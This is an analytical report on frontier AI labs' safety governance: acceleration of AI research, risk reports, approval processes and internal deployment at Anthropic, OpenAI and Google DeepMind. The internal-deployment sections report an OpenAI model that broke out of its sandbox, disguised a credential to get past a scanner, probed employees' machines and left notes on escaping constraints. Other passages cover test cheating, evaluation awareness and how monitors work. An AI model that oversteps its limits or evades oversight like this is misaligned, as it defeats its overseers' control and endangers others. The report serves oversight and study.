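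Six weeks later the finding looked much less secure. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the Opus 5.5 card had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7. METR's estimate in November was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this was higher because METR had included new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of those models finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reported. A judgement made when a model is released can therefore be out of date for the company that made the model.

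METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain. If the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which makes the speed-up from AI alone about 1.7. That is below 2, but METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were 1.3 or 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

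However, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. Progress may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025.

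The evidence cannot settle whether AI has doubled the pace, so the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that the threshold had not been reached, and an estimate of a 1.9-fold increase would not have been enough. In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that it is. The newer wording is more cautious about causes, since AI need only plausibly be responsible for a doubling, but Anthropic must first observe or expect the doubling.

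### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

Five days before it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic published a figure that seems to contradict its finding. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

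Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale that the index uses, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

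The index measures who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast the results improve. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how far apart the two can be. If a share f of a job becomes k times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. But the shared work gets faster too. If the 26 percent that Claude leads went ten times as fast, the 64 percent it collaborates on went one and a half times as fast and the last 10 percent stayed the same, the total speed-up would be about 1.8. If collaboration doubled the speed of its share instead, the total would be about 2.2. These speeds are invented, and the index may not measure shares of working time, but the examples show that an index value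 of 26 percent is compatible with an acceleration above or below the threshold.

At Anthropic, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. When code is easier to produce, people are also encouraged to write code they would not have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled why a large increase in code need not bring an equal increase in research progress, though he notes that others at METR disagree. One commenter on his post described testing many more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

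The index has its own weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic builds it from internal records such as Slack messages. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings, but a change of a few points would be weak evidence of a real shift.

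### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI describes its progress by comparing its systems to human research staff. *Research acceleration* announced in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

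The claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate that agents succeed at 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of those successes needed human intervention. If the 35 percent includes those cases, agents finish fewer than one in five such tasks unaided. OpenAI's intern must therefore be doing tasks that are better defined than most, or completing them only some of the time. "Intern" is not a level in the Preparedness Framework, so reaching it triggers no safeguard.

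### Safeguards without proof

A developer that cannot rule out a capability can apply the safeguards as a precaution, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, before it had concluded that the model was Critical in hacking. A precautionary rating reflects the developer's uncertainty, but it is easy to misread as a finding that the model has the capability.

The case for precaution is simple. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C their cost. Precaution is worthwhile when

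p × H > C

For biological weapons, H is so large that even a small p is enough to justify safeguards. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could not substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, yet it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and 5.1. Such safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic also chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass the model's cyber safeguards, while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests they block.

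Anthropic's card contains no comparable precautionary rating for AI research. Filtering customers' requests would help little with this risk, because the danger comes from the company's own use of its models, and a safeguard that slowed this use would slow the company. But under version 3.4, crossing the research threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything, so a precautionary rating would have been a relatively small burden.

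### Models that cheat or recognise a test

All these judgements assume that a test result reflects what the model can do. Cheating undermines that assumption, and it is why METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) to more than 270 (nearly seven 40-hour weeks). The estimate depends on whether a run in which the model cheated counts as a failure, which lowers it, or as a success, which raises it. Neither choice is clearly right, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring has not done the task but might have been able to do it without cheating. A developer could therefore argue either that long research projects are beyond the model or that they are not, depending on which estimate it used.

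Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can distort results in the other direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do, which makes it look safer or weaker than it is. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic reported in the model's card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that further analysis suggested it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

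One way to detect either problem is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. How well this works is part of a model's monitorability, meaning how well overseers can tell what it is doing from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which also weakens other evidence. METR took some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, but overseers lose that comfort if a model's reasoning reveals less. If they then find no misbehavior, it might mean that the model behaved well or that they couldn't see what it did.

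Measuring the pace of a whole company avoids some of these problems, because a model would have to underperform in months of real work as well as in a test. But the measurement comes late and still relies on benchmark scores. Anthropic expects the difficulty to grow. Its policy recommends that once AI has automated research, developers should consider that AI systems might have manipulated much of the key evidence, since those systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments. AI has already begun to do such analysis on a small scale, as the August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

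### Who is in a position to check

Critics object that a developer chooses the tests, marks them and announces the result, even though a bad result could delay its work and cost it money. The miscounted survey answer supports this worry, and so does a finding by METR. It compared the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

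The developers reply that outsiders cannot see enough to judge whether a level has been reached. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Events have partly supported this argument. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, as Mowshowitz points out. METR changed its view after seeing the internal data.

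Outsiders lack access to developers' records only because developers have not granted it. Once Anthropic opened its records, METR could examine training data, staff surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interview about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Its redactions also prevent the public from checking METR's assessment, which matters more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. METR accepts no payment for its work, but it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models.

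Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but a weaker reason to let Anthropic alone judge whether it has reached the threshold, since an outside assessor could publish a verdict without revealing those methods. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see METR's full report of about 100 pages, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

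## Risk reports, safety cases and who signs off

After a developer assesses a model's capabilities, someone has to decide whether to go ahead with it. For their most serious decisions, all three companies rely on written arguments, which people inside the company usually approve.

### How a safety case works

A safety case needs more than a list of test results. The developer must state its claim about a model in a particular use, what supports that claim, what it assumes, how much risk remains and what it has decided. Anthropic makes this kind of argument about misalignment in its August 2026 Risk Report, which mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

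Anthropic's overall claim is that these models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic divides it into eight smaller claims. These include, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

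Anthropic concludes that undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the details of how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. This conclusion is stronger than any single line of evidence supports, since Anthropic rates two as making such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two as making it only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but a model that recognises tests could undermine more than one of them at once.

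Anthropic states as a separate claim its assumption that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. It also lists as limitations that the models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be more harmful and harder to find than expected.

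The remaining risk depends on how these parts combine. In simplified form,

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(able to do it, if misaligned) × P(not stopped, if misaligned and able)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three chances are 2, 10 and 30 percent. The risk is then 0.06 percent. But a misaligned model might hide its abilities from testers and know how to avoid monitoring. If that raises the last two chances to 50 and 80 percent, the risk is 0.8 percent, about 13 times as high. A developer therefore cannot simply multiply reassuring results from separate tests. Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from undetected, pervasive misalignment, so its argument depends heavily on that misalignment being absent.

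Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risks, and why. The policy sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### What Anthropic must write down

Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report before it made these reports compulsory. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

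Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and then assess the overall risk. Anthropic must also review any safeguards that changed or lapsed since the last report, and whether its decisions to start using models internally still look reasonable.

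The reports cover every public model and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. They automatically cover any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Since July 2026, Anthropic's risk reports have only had to describe the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted more time to be thorough without having to add last-minute developments. The August report described the company as of 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

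Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. It must do the same when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, analyses a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later the company clarified that some passages covered only alignment failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks.

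Training gets less formal attention. The policy makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out and for approving "relevant" development decisions, but it does not generally require a Risk Report before a training run. The August report does cover sandboxing and monitoring during training and evaluation, and a review before a model's first internal use. Readers can therefore learn how Anthropic manages training risks, but often only after the training has happened.

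Anthropic may redact a public report for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or personal privacy. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a short reason. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), all staff with regular clearance could read the full report. Since July, the company has had to share it with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer of them may now have the information they need to notice an omission.

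### Who has to agree

Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect comments from colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders. In February the policy called for "separate internal reviewers", but the current version calls for "comprehensive internal feedback" and does not require it to come from a separate group.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report and the decision afterwards.

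They must approve the report themselves if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose it. This rule requires more people to approve the report when the company is making its most convenient argument. It also gives management a reason to describe a risk as low in itself, because management can then approve the report without them.

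The Trust is a five-person body tasked with holding Anthropic to its public mission. In July 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, as a trustee. Trustees are independent of management and investors and own no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). Under the policy, the Trust receives regular briefings and is consulted on changes to the rules. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

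The Trust influences Anthropic mainly through the board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven on which the Trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The Trust can therefore be sure of only three seats. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold the company accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

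Unless the Trust demands one, Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so when it found in September that Claude Opus 5.5 had not, no review was automatically required.

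When a review takes place, the reviewer receives a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, by which time it may already have acted. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism of its reasoning and redactions as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

Anthropic has also sought reviews that it was not required to get. METR saw an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places. For the February report's section on automated research, METR published one review of the original text and another that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the criticism changed.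 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised a METR verdict in October, in which METR questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

### What the August 2026 report found

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, 186 pages long, on 14 August. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models, but it was not slowing development broadly.

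According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for the older Mythos Preview. He could see several good reasons for holding Model 2 back. It might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers.

Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its tests had become too easy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged, and that AI had made research significantly faster, though Anthropic believed it had not yet doubled the speed. It is unclear whether the rating had changed. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's analysis, treats it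 as unchanged, but METR's review gives the February rating as "very low".

A written risk assessment can be wrong because a safeguard that the company believes is running is not. The most concrete failure involved Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, in this case about biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations in which about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, and it later revised its earlier assessment of the risk for the worse. The disclosure does not show that anyone got help with a weapon.

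No later Risk Report is known to have appeared by late November 2026. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

### Safety goals that Anthropic can change

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what the company intends to do about safety over the coming months. Anthropic calls the items public goals rather than "hard commitments" and promises to report on its progress. It may revise the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it could not meet them.

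By October 2026 the results were mixed. Anthropic had met one goal early by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons filters. The company compared the system with participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find such weaknesses. In 24 comparisons (eight questions, each tried on three generations of filters), the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

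The company delayed the first phase of its experimental security projects from May to the end of September to work on more urgent security improvements. It then judged that it had "broadly achieved" the phase's goals. It had built prototypes of extremely secure working environments to see how much they would slow its staff, but had put less effort into the matching physical security.

Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, which included checking whether training data and rewards agreed with the published principles for Claude's behaviour. Those checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. The company also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. The Roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, although Anthropic still promises to keep the published principles up to date.

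The remaining goals include the planned logs of AI development work, due by January 2027. Anthropic has until July 2027 to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. But it thinks AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but some of the security work could come too late even if Anthropic keeps to its timetable.

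### Approval at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence under the Preparedness Framework. Employees first write a Capabilities Report, which the group uses to advise on whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, employees write a Safeguards Report, in which they match each way the model could cause severe harm with the protections against it and estimate the remaining risk.

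OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, then decides and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Management also decides first at Anthropic, but OpenAI differs in having its advisers review the case as a standing group.

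In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should have a safety case before continuing reinforcement learning on its frontier models. Most of its framework's requirements apply at a later stage.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the model changes during the run, and tests of the current model are weak evidence of what it will be able to do after another month of training. The case therefore has to rely more on the sandbox, the monitoring, and agreed points at which staff stop to test the model and update the case, rather than approving the whole run based on the model's starting point.

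Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, allowed general release of a model at a Critical level only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had judged the safety case adequate. Response plans would go for approval to bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Google DeepMind also committed to updating a safety case after release if new testing or a changed view of the threats called for it.

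The wording shows that there is a review, but not who would make the final decision on a particular model. The chain of approval is clearer at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also tells the public more about its reasoning. In March 2026, GovAI knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to go ahead in a similarly structured way.

### From fixed requirements to written judgement

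In February 2026, Anthropic gave several reasons for no longer tying each capability level to a fixed set of safeguards. The company said its models sometimes came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

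A single company might also have been unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later levels. RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out another flaw in the old system. A company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so meant costly safeguards or a pause. A written report lets the company acknowledge a danger without automatically having to stop work. Anthropic raised its own estimate of the misalignment risk in the August report, which gives this argument some support.

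Anthropic can acknowledge a danger and carry on. It has dropped its requirement for a written case about misaligned goals and its pledge to pause. GovAI objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. It also doubts that reporting an unacceptable risk would alarm the public and governments as much as pausing would.

Fixed requirements are easier to check, too. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its deadline. The delay probably did little harm, but anyone with the dates could see that the company had broken a rule. If the company rates a risk "low" and a critic thinks it is moderate, the critic has no similar way to show that the company broke a rule.

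Anthropic's experience supports both approaches. It credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against biological weapons, which suggests that firm requirements can get difficult safety work done. But the requirement did not ensure that the filters ran everywhere. The gap opened while the old policy was in force and lasted almost a year, and the company disclosed it in one of its new reports.

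In a related criticism, relayed by Mowshowitz, the political advocate Nathan Calvin says that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Replying to Calvin's wider criticism, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the company's extensive reports among the costly steps it had taken for safety.

GovAI thinks Anthropic could have replaced some of the lost requirements with ones it could meet alone. Anthropic could guarantee a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals, commit to working with independent review bodies as they develop, or require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. The board requirement would still depend on judging capability, but the company would not have to know years in advance which safeguards a future model will need.

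## Using a new model inside the company before release

A developer's staff often start using a model well before the company decides whether to release it. The model then works with the company's code and systems before many people have seen how it behaves.

### Access that customers never get

OpenAI keeps a model in a sandbox while training and testing it. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A sandbox strict enough to prevent all harm would make most of this work impossible. At this stage OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding systems and live monitoring, even though it still has little experience of how the model behaves.

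Researchers also often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the safeguards meant for customers, according to the AI news site Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A dishonest employee or an intruder in the company's systems could use one to run a large cyberattack.

The model may also help to build its successor. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power spent on writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A model that writes the code for experiments could hide an inconvenient result or lead researchers to pursue an approach that doesn't work. This is hard to spot in research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Even without a hostile aim, a model that tried too hard to complete its task might weaken oversight that got in the way. Transformer relays a Reuters report that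 one OpenAI model used internally left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints.

### A model that would not stop at a barrier

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had temporarily suspended staff access to the model.

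The company had allowed only limited, monitored use. Earlier models that met a barrier in their sandbox usually stopped and went back to the user, but the new model often kept trying.

In one internal test, OpenAI entered the model in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. Confusion over the conflicting instructions could explain why the model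 chose GitHub, as a careless person might have done the same, but it less easily explains why the model spent an hour breaking out of the sandbox.

In another case, the model found that other systems had already solved the problem it was working on, and that their solutions were private. It tried to get the solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

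After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, though no law required it to. One employee, who posts as Roon, thought it was a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular tool even though doing so hurt its own research. Transformer calculates that OpenAI did not publicly disclose the GitHub incident until at least ten weeks after it happened. When the company celebrated the model's mathematical work in May, it did not mention the misbehaviour.

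### Monitoring the whole run

OpenAI made several changes before restoring access to the model. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and reports that improving a model's results on them also made the model behave more safely in real use. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model further. A model trained to remember instructions stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also gave users better ways to see what the model had done during a long session.

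The fourth change was a new kind of monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting round a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Most safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In the case of the disguised credential, each step could have passed such a check, because coding agents routinely look up submissions, read files and rearrange text, but together the steps were harmful.

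Someone has to make that decision, because a monitor for rare events produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that staff run 10,000 sessions and the model misbehaves in ten of them. A monitor that catches 95 percent of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones raises about 210 alarms, of which only nine or ten are real. With so many false alarms, users could get into the habit of dismissing warnings. OpenAI deliberately made its first version cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Its Preparedness Framework suggests checking that users reliably understand alerts and act on them before significant harm occurs, but the July account includes no such check.

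In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger system that depends less on the user. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the full sequence of activity, including any visible reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

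OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so an agent could carry on for about an hour even if everyone met their targets. IT之家 reports that by November the company also had a "control room" that could stop research workloads within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop.

Coverage had been a bigger weakness in OpenAI's monitoring than speed. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated on internal deployment and the main reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI says it was monitoring all internal deployments with tools by November.

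### The evidence for giving the model back

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish the number of reruns or the share of unwanted actions caught.

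The size of the test matters even if the result was perfect. If no serious action slips through in n independent reruns, the true rate of serious misses could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

With 30 reruns, the safeguards could be missing almost one serious action in ten. OpenAI also notes that the reruns did not reproduce the incidents exactly, and that the model did not always misbehave again. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so the test shows that they work against familiar failures. It is much weaker evidence that they would work against failures nobody has seen yet, which were the original problem.

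The low-severity examples are also less reassuring than the label suggests. In one, for no good reason, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. In another, it gave a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. Neither did serious harm, but in both cases the model attempted more than it achieved, and a count of serious incidents would miss the attempts.

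OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The next day it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI was also running its strongest models outside the monitored deployment, and the new monitoring did not cover this test.

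OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that developers should learn from limited use that they can halt. The July case supports the first conclusion, but the second assumes that mistakes made during limited use stay inside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. Limited use is a sensible way to find faults if the limits hold, but OpenAI discovered in the GitHub case that they had not.

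### What the frameworks require of internal use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they represent a substantial increase in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI must test these models against the framework's thresholds before staff deploy them. The tests measure capabilities, but the July failures concerned how the model used abilities it had.

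OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models rated High in hacking, but they need to be in place only before "large-scale" internal deployment, a term the framework does not define. OpenAI described its use of the July model as limited, so this rule would probably not have applied, whatever the model's rating.

Where the rule does apply, OpenAI must show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. It can use one or more of five arguments:

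- the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself;
- it has good values, even in unfamiliar situations;
- it follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm;
- people or other AI systems would catch it in time;
- it lacks the access it would need.

The July model caused nothing close to severe harm, but its behavior shows how quickly these arguments can weaken. It worked alone for long periods, ignored an instruction and got out of its sandbox. The framework lists an attempt to escape a container as evidence that a model does not follow instructions. The model's values are open to dispute, since it was frank about what it was doing. That left OpenAI relying mainly on oversight, which may be why it put so much effort into the monitor. More than a year earlier, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman had called the suggested safeguards against misalignment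 inadequate.

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, adds little because it covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use of a covered model if the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind originally reviewed safety cases only before releasing a model outside the company. In September 2025, it extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models at its advanced research levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). It reasoned that such models might act without direction and would probably be used to develop AI. The rule now covers "high-risk" internal use. As written, it is the strictest of the three, because the safety case must exist before the use begins. But a model that is persistent and good at getting round barriers could still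 fall short of both research levels. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also found that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic mainly requires itself to explain internal use, both in its Risk Reports and in the analyses it must produce between them. Staff can already be using a model by the time its analysis appears. But the requirement doesn't depend on a particular level of research ability, so a model like OpenAI's could be covered because of its behaviour alone.

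Companies also differ on when outsiders test a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, asked developers whether external safety tests had finished before broad internal use. The answers in its *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) ranged from "before" to "after". One answer in between was that outside tests for hacking, scheming and awareness of being tested had come before broad internal use.

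### Staff who doubt that the models can be released

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

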